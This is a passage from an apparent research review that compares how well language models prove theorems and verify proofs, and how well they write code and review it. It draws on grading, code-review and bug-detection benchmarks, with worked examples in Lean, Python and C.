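Rejecting a flawed solution is easier than finding where it goes wrong. GPT-5 rejected at least one step in 148 of the 158 flawed solutions. When the researchers asked it only for the number of the first flawed step, it was right for 99 of the 158. It found the first error more often when it had to judge every step, perhaps because this made it read each one more closely.

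Longer reasoning also helped. On a combined score (the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates), gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 at low reasoning effort to 75 at high effort. A majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly helped. If a verifier usually misses a flaw in a quick check, most of its verdicts will be wrong, and so will the majority vote.

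### What accepting everything would score

Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models that had written the solutions check its own work. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the model had got right with the share it judged correctly. The second share was higher for nearly all solutions. They took this as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving, so a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the generator.

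This comparison favours checking. Suppose a model gets 6 of 10 steps right and then accepts all 10. Its verdicts are right for the same 6 steps, so it scores 60% at both tasks without checking anything. If it instead rejects one of the four flawed steps and accepts the other nine, it scores 70% at checking and appears better at checking than at producing, although it missed three of the four flaws.

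A verifier that accepts every step has an accuracy of *p*, the share of the generator's steps that are correct, so only accuracy above *p* is evidence of skill. This excess is (1 − *p*) × TNR − *p* × (1 − TPR), which is the share of all steps that are flawed and caught minus the share that are correct but wrongly rejected.

The last column of the table gives this excess for the steps of all three generators together. GPT-5 is clearly skilled at checking. Llama 3.3 has very little skill, and Qwen2.5-7B would have done better by accepting every step. The excess also depends on the share of steps that are correct. If that share had been 90%, GPT-5's excess would have been only about 3 points with the same TPR and TNR.

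The comparison also gives little evidence on whether a weak model can check a strong one, because each model was checking its own work. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators, was also a poor judge of the other two models' mistakes. The small open model gpt-oss-20B caught more flawed steps than Claude Sonnet 4 did, which is more encouraging, but a small model isn't necessarily weak at mathematics.

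### Verdicts on whole proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges with experience of olympiads at or near international level marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each makes mistakes independently with probability *e*, then (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.904, which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge.

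On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, nearly as often as a second person would. Only 36% of the proofs were correct, so GPT-4.1's score of 61.4% was lower than the 64% a verifier would get by rejecting everything. The better verifiers scored lower on harder mathematics. On 560 proofs from an undergraduate competition, GPT-5's score fell from 89.3% to 83.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 85.4% to 70.9%.

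Agreement with human judges is an imperfect measure of a verifier's accuracy. When the judges disagreed, it was usually because one of them had overlooked an error. Some errors must therefore have been missed in proofs that only one judge read, and a verifier that found one of these would be marked wrong.

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, February 2026) reported much more lenient grading in university mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems in ten fields, from analysis to graph theory, and 48 experts graded the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven models then graded the same proofs with a rubric. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass.

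The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 had the closest pass rate, 72.2%, but partly because its mistakes cancelled out. It failed 12.3% of the proofs that the experts had passed, and passed 39.6% of those that they had failed. In 100 proofs, it would wrongly fail about 8 and wrongly pass about 13. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The pass rates imply that GPT-5.2 Pro passed about 91% of the proofs that the experts had passed. It failed 62% of those that they had failed, so its balanced accuracy was about 77%.

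The direction of error also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher than the experts' on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 too low, perhaps because they marked proofs down for not deriving steps that experts consider routine. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models give high scores to combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous. They may be right, but the models that wrote the proofs also did especially badly in combinatorics, which left more room to score proofs too high. Even a grader that gave every proof 0.9 would look most lenient in the field with the worst proofs.

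Appearance had some influence on the scores of Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, which rose slightly with the density of mathematical typesetting in a proof. The scores of GPT-5.2 Pro did not rise with it.

### Marking schemes and reference solutions

Competitions usually give partial credit, so a grader has to judge how far an incomplete proof got as well as whether it is valid. A marking scheme divides the points among the main steps. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give an example for a problem about showing that a polynomial has a root that is not a real number. The scheme awards the seven available points as follows:

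- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials both have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that the roots of such a polynomial cannot all be real and different

A proof can get at most 5 points if its argument for the last item is flawed, and testing specific examples earns nothing.

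Ma and colleagues built a benchmark called ProofBench from 435 proofs of 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the marking schemes, and experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable. Experts then graded the proofs from 0 to 7, treating the scheme as a guide so that valid alternative routes could still earn full marks. When more than one expert graded a proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The researchers then had models grade the same proofs with different amounts of help. The results for o3, the best grader overall, were:

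| Help given to o3 | Average error, in points | Marks within one point of the experts' | Average over-marking, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 50% | 0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65% | 0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 73% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 77% | −0.01 |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. Without either, o3 gave too much credit to bad proofs in particular, over-marking those that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points, probably because it failed to identify how much of the problem was still unsolved. The final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both the scheme and the solution and takes the median of five marks, which lowers the average error to 0.93.

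As with the rubrics for financial tasks, some of this improvement comes from telling the model how the experts allocated the points. When Ma and colleagues replaced the marking scheme with another model's, or with a new draft from the same model, o3 agreed less with the experts.

Dekoninck and colleagues found that reference solutions made little difference to how accurately models judged proofs correct or incorrect. GPT-5's accuracy changed from 89.3% to 89.0%, and o3's from 83.1% to 85.9%, which is within the margin of error. A reference solution helps show how much of a partial proof is complete, but it may not help much in finding a subtle error in a proof that takes a different approach. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that replacing one rubric with a stricter one barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts. Marking schemes could still be useful, because the model had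 a rubric both times and the experts used only the first one.

Accurate marks help in choosing among proofs. In a separate test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and graders tried to pick the best proof for each problem. Human experts gave ProofGrader's choices an average of 4.14 points, close to the 4.62 that perfect choices would have earned. The choices of a version of o3 that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, since it couldn't rank proofs with the same label. Developers also use marking schemes in training. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model according to the marks that another model gave its proofs under such schemes. If the grader consistently overlooks an error, the prover gets rewarded for proofs that contain it.

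*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), the latest grading study, is less favourable to models than Ma and colleagues' results. The researchers took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and planted errors that should lower the mark by a certain number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which divides the average squared difference between two sets of marks by what that average would be if the same marks were paired at random, then subtracts the result from 1. Perfect agreement therefore gives 1 and chance gives 0.

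The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. With both kinds of help, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.64, Gemini 3 Pro 0.45 and Kimi K2.5 0.28. Kimi's marks were on average 2.15 points too high. This help improved scores less than in Ma and colleagues' study, and it made some smaller models worse. A planted error leaves most of the official solution intact, so a flawed solution may seem correct because it resembles the reference.

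Ospanov and colleagues improved the marks by having the model first argue for each mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair these justifications are, with more effort spent on the promising or uncertain ones. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average over-marking from 1.38 points to 0.34, so the model could grade better than its ordinary marks suggested. But the test used only six problems and planted errors, so the exact figures may not carry over to proofs that models write themselves. The newest frontier models might also do better.

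### The same models as provers and verifiers

In the smaller studies, the best provers were also the best verifiers. In Pandit and colleagues' study, GPT-5 came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro second and Claude Sonnet 4 third at both tasks, if provers are ranked by how many of their solutions were fully correct. In Ma and colleagues' study, o3 was the best at both. In Dekoninck and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better at both than the open models Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, although the differences in grading were small enough to be due to chance.

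*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026), a larger comparison, shows a weaker link between writing proofs and checking them. It tested ten models, one of them at two settings. The models wrote proofs for 200 undergraduate and 45 doctoral-level problems, and separately judged 888 proofs that experts had labelled. The table ranks the models by their scores on the undergraduate problems and by the balanced accuracy of their verdicts.

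| Model | Proving score | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy | Proving rank | Checking rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 64.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% | 1 | 1= |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 67.2% | 2 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.4% | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 53.3 | 78.4% | 73.8% | 76.1% | 4 | 1= |
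| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 5 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.0 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 72.0% | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0% | 49.0% | 71.5% | 7 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 74.7% | 8 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 91.5% | 55.2% | 73.4% | 9 | 5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 27.0 | 95.2% | 38.7% | 67.0% | 10 | 9= |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95.2% | 38.7% | 67.0% | 11 | 9= |

The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.44. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8. Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest exception. It proved almost three times as many undergraduate theorems as gpt-oss-120b, but their verdicts were about equally reliable. (The last two models have identical rates, which may be a copying error, but Opus 4.8 would be far down the checking ranking in any case.)

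Much of the mismatch comes from differences in how strict the models are. Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all valid proofs and most invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected more of both. The rank correlation between proving ability and the ability to reject invalid proofs is 0.48, or 0.86 without Opus 4.8. Excluding a model after seeing the results proves nothing by itself, but the change shows how much one lenient model can affect the correlation. It also suggests that better provers usually catch more flaws, as Kong and colleagues concluded.

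Two features of the study could weaken the link. The researchers kept only proofs that a model had judged inconsistently over several attempts, which removed most of the obvious mistakes. The proving scores came from an automatic verifier, whose errors could favour some provers over others.

Kong and colleagues trained that verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations. It judges each proof eight times, and a proof passes only if all eight verdicts are positive. Suppose a single verdict accepts 98% of valid proofs and 60% of invalid ones. If the verdicts were independent, eight of them would accept 85% of the valid proofs but fewer than 2% of the invalid ones. Real verdicts on the same proof tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Still, requiring unanimity can help when a majority vote doesn't, because one negative verdict is enough to reject a flawed proof.

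Many correct rejections also had the wrong explanation. When a rejection counted only if its reasons matched the experts' analysis well enough, GPT-5.5's true negative rate (TNR) at extra-high effort fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore missed or misdescribed what was wrong, which would mislead anyone trying to repair the proof.

### Research-level proofs

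Proofs of new research results usually have no marking scheme, and few people can grade them, so researchers often use models to score other models. The choice of verifier can change the result a great deal. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) took 120 lemmas, which are smaller results that support a main theorem, from papers posted in one week of April 2026. GPT-5.5 wrote a proof of each. GPT-5.5 accepted 49 of its own proofs, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 62 and Gemini 3.1 accepted 79, so GPT-5.5's success rate was 41%, 52% or 66% depending on the verifier. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 disagreed on at least 30 proofs, so one of them must have been wrong on each.

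The strictest verifier isn't necessarily the most accurate, since it may reject sound proofs. In an earlier round with models from 2025, mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that models had accepted and confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on the model. These figures indicate how far to trust an acceptance, but not how many sound proofs the models rejected. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test on recent research in theoretical computer science, also relies on an automatic verifier, whose prompt the researchers developed with 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs that experts had reviewed. The best prover scored 71% on this test.

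### Formal checking in Lean

A formal proof avoids the need to trust a model's verdict on the steps. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. The claim about odd numbers looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem odd_add_odd (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b)
```

In it, *a* and *b* are integers, *ha* and *hb* are the assumptions that each is odd, and the conclusion is that *a* + *b* is even. In Lean, "*a* is odd" means that some integer *k* satisfies *a* = 2*k* + 1. A proof can use the first assumption to obtain such a *k*, and the second to obtain an integer *m* with *b* = 2*m* + 1. The false proof fails at this point because it writes *b* as 2*k* + 1, reusing the same *k* without justification.

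A small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the rules of logic. The result does not depend on whether the proof is elegant, takes an unfamiliar route or comes from an unreliable model. The prover has to do more work because it must spell out details that a human reader would accept without comment.

This extra work used to be a serious obstacle. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues compared formal and ordinary proofs on problems from the Putnam, a US undergraduate competition. The best formal prover they compared solved less than 19% of the problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% in ordinary language. They also noted that Seed-Prover, a formal system that works as an agent, had solved 50% of the full set of Putnam problems. Models have improved a great deal since, and some now produce major results with formal proofs.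 Developers can check properties of software in a similar way.

Lean checks whether the steps of a proof follow, but not whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. The false proof about odd numbers is a valid proof that adding an odd number to itself gives an even number. If someone wrote that statement in Lean by mistake, the kernel would accept the proof, and the original claim would still be unproved. Definitions can cause subtler mismatches. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula with subtraction may not mean what a mathematician expects. If the assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them.

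A person or a model therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, but a research result may depend on many new definitions, each of which has to be right. The same problem arises when a verifier translates parts of an ordinary proof into formal language to test them. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes a system that does this and also scores how faithful each formal statement is to the original. The score matters because a mistranslated step can pass the formal check even if the original step is wrong. The kernel also can't determine what a theorem means in practice. If a model proved a theorem about an encryption method, for example, Lean could confirm the proof, but cryptographers would still have to judge whether the theorem put real encryption at risk.

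## Writing code and reviewing code

Programs have an automatic check of their own. A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Like a formal proof checker, a test is reliable only about what someone has written down for it to check. Suppose an online shop charges £5 for delivery but delivers free when an order comes to more than £50. The manager asks for free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and a programmer replaces one line, marked here with a minus sign, with another, marked with a plus:

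```
  def delivery_charge(total):
-     if total > 50:
+     if total >= 50:
          return 0
      return 5
```

The tests confirm that an order of £50 now travels free and that an order of £49 still costs £5 to deliver. But another file, which the programmer never opened, calculates refunds:

```
  def refund(total):
      if total > 50:
          return total
      return total + 5
```

This code refunds the delivery charge to customers who paid it, but it still uses the old rule to decide who paid, so a customer who spends exactly £50 now pays nothing for delivery and gets £55 back on returning the order. Every test passes, including an old one that expects this refund.

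The programmer could satisfy the request and the tests without knowing that the refund code existed. A reviewer has to work out what the manager wanted, such as whether the £50 counts before or after a discount voucher. The reviewer also has to notice what is missing from the change and follow the change's effects into code that nobody edited. Solving the task again works well for checking maths answers but helps less here, because the reviewer would probably change the same line and forget the refunds too.

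Developers usually review code in pull requests, which are proposals to change a project. Each pull request comes with a description and a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. The project's maintainers then merge the change or ask for corrections.

### Passing tests is not enough

Scores for writing code mostly come from tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs tests on the model's fix. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 fixes by models from 2024 and 2025, along with 47 human fixes that the projects had merged. They did not know which fixes came from models and which from humans.

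The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much such verdicts vary. Even adjusted for this, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their test scores, and roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some only had poor style, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and might have fixed many of these faults if someone had pointed them out.

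Test scores therefore overstate how well models write code. A model that passes 80% of tests and finds 30% of the issues in a review looks far better at writing than at reviewing, but the tests don't cover many of the faults a reviewer has to find.

### Issues that human reviewers raised

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected 350 pull requests with their human reviewers' comments and had eight models review a sample of 100. Given the diff and a short summary of it, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues the human reviewers had raised. (The paper's abstract gives the lower figure as 15%.) Depending on the model, 19% to 42% of its comments described code it had not seen or made false claims about the code.

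The models clearly missed a lot, but the test probably exaggerates how much. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, were already old. The prompt asked for four to six issues, so a model that followed it could find at most 24% of the issues in a pull request with 25 human comments. No second person reviewed the same changes, so nobody knows what a human would have scored.

More context made the reviews worse. Kumar's overall score combines detection with other qualities and subtracts penalties for false and repetitive comments. It fell for all eight models when the prompt also included information about the surrounding code. Adding information about the tests as well raised two models' scores slightly, but all eight stayed below their original scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 even on issues that depend on nearby code, where context should help most.

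Kumar attributes the result to the extra material drawing the models' attention away from the changed lines. The extra material may also have pushed some of those lines out of the prompt. The prompts contained only about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and the fullest version aimed to give the diff 40% of that space. The system left out any file that did not fit. Since the pull requests added 218 lines on average, the models may not have seen some of the code that people had criticised. The result therefore provides little evidence about models that can open files as they need them.

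A more general difficulty is that human comments are an incomplete answer key. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) examined a key of 136 issues that experts had identified in 50 pull requests. At least three review tools had independently raised each of 41 concerns that were not in the key. Six issues in the key were not found by any of 20 tools. People who went through the same pull requests again kept finding real issues that earlier passes had missed. Some of the 41 concerns may be false alarms, because tools built on similar models may make the same mistakes. But scoring against an incomplete key will count some correct comments as errors, and it can understate the detection rate if models easily find the missing issues.

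Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues avoid relying on an answer key by counting a comment as useful if the developer acts on it. Most of the researchers work for the company that runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks. They have applied the method to more than 500,000 pull requests. In the month to 20 April 2026, developers acted on 75.5% of the suggestions from the best tool by this measure. The tool with the widest coverage had raised 49.9% of the issues that developers fixed after its review. These scores are much better than those in *SWE-PRBench*, but they leave out faults that neither the tool nor the developer noticed. Experts judged a sample of 150 comments and found that 60.7% identified real issues.

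False alarms are easier to study when some of the code has no known faults. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used 500 pull requests in which a reviewer had asked for a change that the developer then made, and 500 in which the researchers could find no such issue. The best combination of tool and model, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 23% of the issues, and only 17% of its comments, about one in six, matched a known issue.

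Some of the unmatched comments were probably valid, and some of the missed issues were matters of taste. The same tool, averaged over several models, found 55% of the logic errors but only 13% of the issues with names and explanatory comments. Two human reviewers might also disagree about whether a variable needs a clearer name.

### Whether better programmers are better reviewers

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 26 models on several coding tasks, but its review scores differ too little to be of much use for ranking reviewers. The scores come from GPT-4o, which rated the quality of each review comment, and all 26 lie between 26.9% and 31.7%. GPT-5 ranked first at writing programs, with 89.9%, and last at reviewing changes, with 26.9%. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved only 31.8% of the programming problems, scored 30.2% for its reviews.

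The same models also judged whether pieces of code contained a security vulnerability. Their scores varied more on this task, from 45.8% to 69.5%, and had a correlation of about 0.2 with their scores for writing programs. With 26 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.55. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at both tasks, but Llama 3.3 70B came third at detecting vulnerabilities and second from last at programming.

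Zeng and colleagues also found that the models ranked differently as reviewers than on coding benchmarks. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet reviewed slightly worse than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers speculate that training for other programming tasks may have made the newer models worse at review. But the scores differ by less than two points out of 100, so chance could also explain the order.

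How readily a model reports problems can have a larger effect. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model that cost about three times as much per review. Of the 136 issues in the experts' answer key, Haiku found 56 and Sonnet found 30. But Haiku also made 116 comments that matched no issue in the key, compared with 55 for Sonnet. About a third of each model's comments matched an issue, so Haiku found more mostly because it wrote more comments.

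On the researchers' own set of 150 samples, Haiku again found more bugs, but a larger share of Sonnet's findings were correct. Sonnet scored higher when serious bugs were given more weight. *SWE-PRBench* is consistent with these results, since the two models found almost the same share of issues but Haiku made more false claims. Haiku, the smaller model, is thus a reasonable choice for a team that can quickly discard bad comments. The results do not show that Haiku understands code better, and Sonnet might find as many bugs if the prompt asked for a longer list.

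Kumar, Bararia and Raj also looked for blind spots that models share. All five models in their study missed everything in 19 of the 150 samples. Some of these may not be real failures, because in the 50 samples from real projects the models seem to have reviewed the change that fixed a bug, and a good reviewer might rightly find nothing wrong with a fix. The answer key was apparently the lines that the fix removed or altered. The near-zero scores reported on real pull requests have the same problem. Kumar et al. also report that pooling two models' findings lowered the share of bugs found, which is impossible if the pool keeps everything that either model found.

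The results on performance bugs are more convincing. Four of the five models found none, and the fifth found hardly any. A typical example is a program that queries a database separately for each customer when it could fetch them all at once. The program's output is correct, and nobody notices the delay with ten customers, but it may be too slow to use with a million. The diff doesn't show how many customers there will be.

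Reasoning before giving a verdict may matter more than size. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 26 models as judges of programs, bug fixes and tests. Fairly small models that reason first, such as Qwen3-8B, could beat models of up to 70 billion parameters that judge without reasoning first. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar benefit in Qwen2.5-14B, where a version with reasoning training scored 16.0 for its reviews and the ordinary version scored 9.0.

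However, all the judges in *CodeJudgeBench* were unstable. Their verdicts could change with the order of the answers, variable names or a misleading comment in the code, none of which affects whether a program works. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also describes verdicts on code as sensitive to the model, the task format and the prompt. Two judges may therefore swap places in a ranking when only the presentation changes.

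### Reading the right file and missing the bug

Bugs that were later confirmed and fixed are a more reliable standard for judging code review than review comments are. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 such bugs to the pull requests that introduced them. The best of nine review systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8%, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. Useful review comments are therefore not evidence that the code is free of serious bugs.

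Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested newer models on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found later. The models worked as agents that could search the project and run its code, and they listed their findings with the most severe first. The researchers did not tell them there was a bug. The table gives averages over the two groups of bugs for six of the ten models.

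| Model | Bug was the first finding | Bug was among the first five | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 33% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% | 48% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36% | 54% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 57% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 58% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 72% | 6.3 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, released about five months later, the share of bugs that appeared among the model's first five findings rose by 24 points, but the share it listed first rose by only 6 points. Opus 4.6 usually listed two or three findings, while Opus 5 listed about six. The longer lists contained more real bugs. But Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the other findings were false alarms, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to report.

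The study also found that six frontier models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of their runs. They reported some problem in that file in 80.2% of runs but identified the bug itself in 56.2%. Opus 5 did better, reporting a problem in 91.9% of runs and identifying the bug in 75%. So in most failures, the models had opened the right file but had not worked out what was wrong with it.

The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it required knowledge of other files or how the program behaves when it runs. The refund error in the shop is the harder kind. The odds were also lower for large changes and for changes meant to fix another bug. Yang and colleagues suggest that when agents review a fix, they concentrate on whether it works and pay less attention to what else it might break.

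Agents also accepted what programmers had written about their own code. In a pull request for Selenium, a tool that controls web browsers, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition was wrong, but every model accepted it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. These are individual cases, but Gao and colleagues measured a related weakness by adding misleading comments to programs. Models' accuracy at predicting the programs' output fell by 16% on average, though GPT-5 was unaffected.

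The models scored lower, by up to 25.5%, on 800 pull requests from two very large private projects at one company. In those projects, 23% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and Yang and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the difference in scores to this. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code and its later fixes during training, but they cannot have seen the private code.

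People and models caught somewhat different bugs. Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs alone, and together with the human reviewers it found 82.1%. This does not show that Opus 5 outperformed people, because the researchers deliberately took half of the bugs from those that reviewers had missed. The combined figure is also too high, because the collection excludes bugs that both people and models overlooked. People were better than the models at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs.

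In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code written by ChatGPT. People who used it wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. Today's models are far more capable, but imaginary bugs are still a problem.

### Recognising their own vulnerable programs

A model may know about a kind of flaw and still write it into a program. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, studied this with security flaws, many of them in lines like this one, written in the language C:

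```
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line reserves memory for *n* whole numbers of 4 bytes each. If the computer stores the size as a 32-bit number, the size wraps round to zero at 2³². With *n* = 2³⁰ + 1, the program needs 4*n* = 2³² + 4 bytes, but the calculation gives 4. The program therefore reserves room for one number and may then write about a billion more into memory that holds other data. An attacker who can choose *n* may be able to crash the program or take control of it.

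Five models wrote programs for 50 security-sensitive tasks. For 90 of the 250 programs, a mathematical solver found an input that would trigger a flaw. Blain and Noiseux then gave 89 of these programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. (The remaining review failed for technical reasons.) The models recognised 70 of the 89 programs (79%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognised all 17 that it had written, and GPT-4o recognised 12 of its 18.

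This suggests that the models knew more about security than they applied when writing code. But all 89 programs were vulnerable, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. Mistral Large, for example, may have called every program vulnerable. A convincing test would also include safe versions of the same programs, with the missing size check added.

Blain and Noiseux compare the 79% with the 55.8% of programs that contained a vulnerability in their main experiment, and describe a gap between reviewing and writing. However, the two figures come from different sets of programs and partly different models, and the review request told the models to look for security flaws, while the ordinary writing task did not. A better comparison uses the same 50 tasks, which the models also attempted with explicit instructions to write secure code. Those instructions reduced the share of vulnerable programs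 only from 64.8% to 60.8%, whereas the models found many of the flaws when asked to review the code. This is some evidence that models use knowledge when reviewing that they don't use when writing, although it's impossible to tell how much without the false alarm rate.

The models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were fairly old by April 2026. Blain and Noiseux also run the company that makes the analysis system they used. The solver's results are stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion, because each comes with an input that triggers the fault. But the solver allowed *n* to take any value, and other code in a complete program might keep *n* from getting that large.

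### How weak reviewers can find many real flaws

AI tools found large numbers of real security flaws in published software during 2026 despite low review scores, partly because a tool with a low detection rate can find many flaws when there are many to find. A tool that detects only one flaw in ten will still find 5,000 in software that contains 50,000. The number of flaws found does not show how many remain, which a detection rate is meant to measure.

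Newer models also explain part of the difference in scores. GPT-5 mini was tested in both studies of confirmed bugs, and found 34% of the bugs in Pereira and colleagues' test and 44% in Yang and colleagues'. Because the model was the same, the gap of about 10 points must come from the bugs, the tools available to the model, or the scoring. Opus 5 found 72% in the second test, 28 points more than GPT-5 mini on the same bugs. Even if some of that lead came from reporting longer lists of problems, the scores of around 30% typical of earlier studies are out of date for the best models.

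Reviewing the same code repeatedly also helps, though less than one might hope. Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash review each pull request ten times and merge the results into one report. The share of issues found rose from 13.9% to 30.4%. Judging from the reported scores, the share of comments that matched a known issue stayed at about 17%, so the proportion of false alarms did not rise. If each review had independently had a 13.9% chance of finding each issue, ten reviews would have found 1 − (1 − 0.139)¹⁰, or about 78%, of the issues. The real gain was much smaller because some issues were missed in nearly every review, and the merging step may have discarded others.

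Yang and colleagues found a smaller gain with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Merging five of its reviews raised its detection rate by 4.7 points but cost more than five times as much as a single review with the standard prompt. Asking for comprehensive findings in a single review raised the rate by 5.3 points and cost slightly less than the standard prompt. The standard prompt had encouraged the model to report only important problems, so the model had probably been leaving out bugs it could already find. The same change of prompt barely affected Opus 5, which already wrote long lists.

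Someone hunting for security flaws can search the same code for days and succeeds if a single attempt finds a way in. A reviewer usually makes one pass over a particular change and has to reach a verdict on it.

The ability to run code may matter even more, because it makes false alarms easier to rule out. If a model flags an input as likely to crash a program, it can run the program on that input to check. Blain and Noiseux ran such tests on seven of the flaws in their study, and six caused the expected fault. A model whose warnings are wrong nine times out of ten can still be valuable if a quick test rules out the false ones.

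In Yang and colleagues' test, Opus 5 sometimes checked code by running it. To find out whether a file would be missing from the finished version of a program, it installed the necessary software, ran part of the build process and confirmed that the file was absent. It also ran a video-downloading tool on nine archived web pages and found that the tool worked on only two. Other models missed these bugs. But running code made up only about 8% of the agents' steps, and no experiment compared the same model with and without the ability to run code. Opus 5 also took more steps than GPT-5.6 Sol, with a median of 35 to 17, which may explain its success as much as running code does.

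A model can confirm a fault by experiment only if it has thought of the fault and can recognise a wrong result. A crash is easy to recognise, but the shop's refund code runs without error and returns £55, the amount its old test checks for. To expose the mistake, a reviewer would have to think of buying something for £50, returning it, and comparing the two amounts.

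## Whether training one skill improves the other

To test whether improving one skill improves the other, researchers train copies of one model, each on a different skill, and test every copy on both. The copies start out identical, so any later difference must come from the training or from chance. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of training in this way.

### Rewarding answers or verdicts

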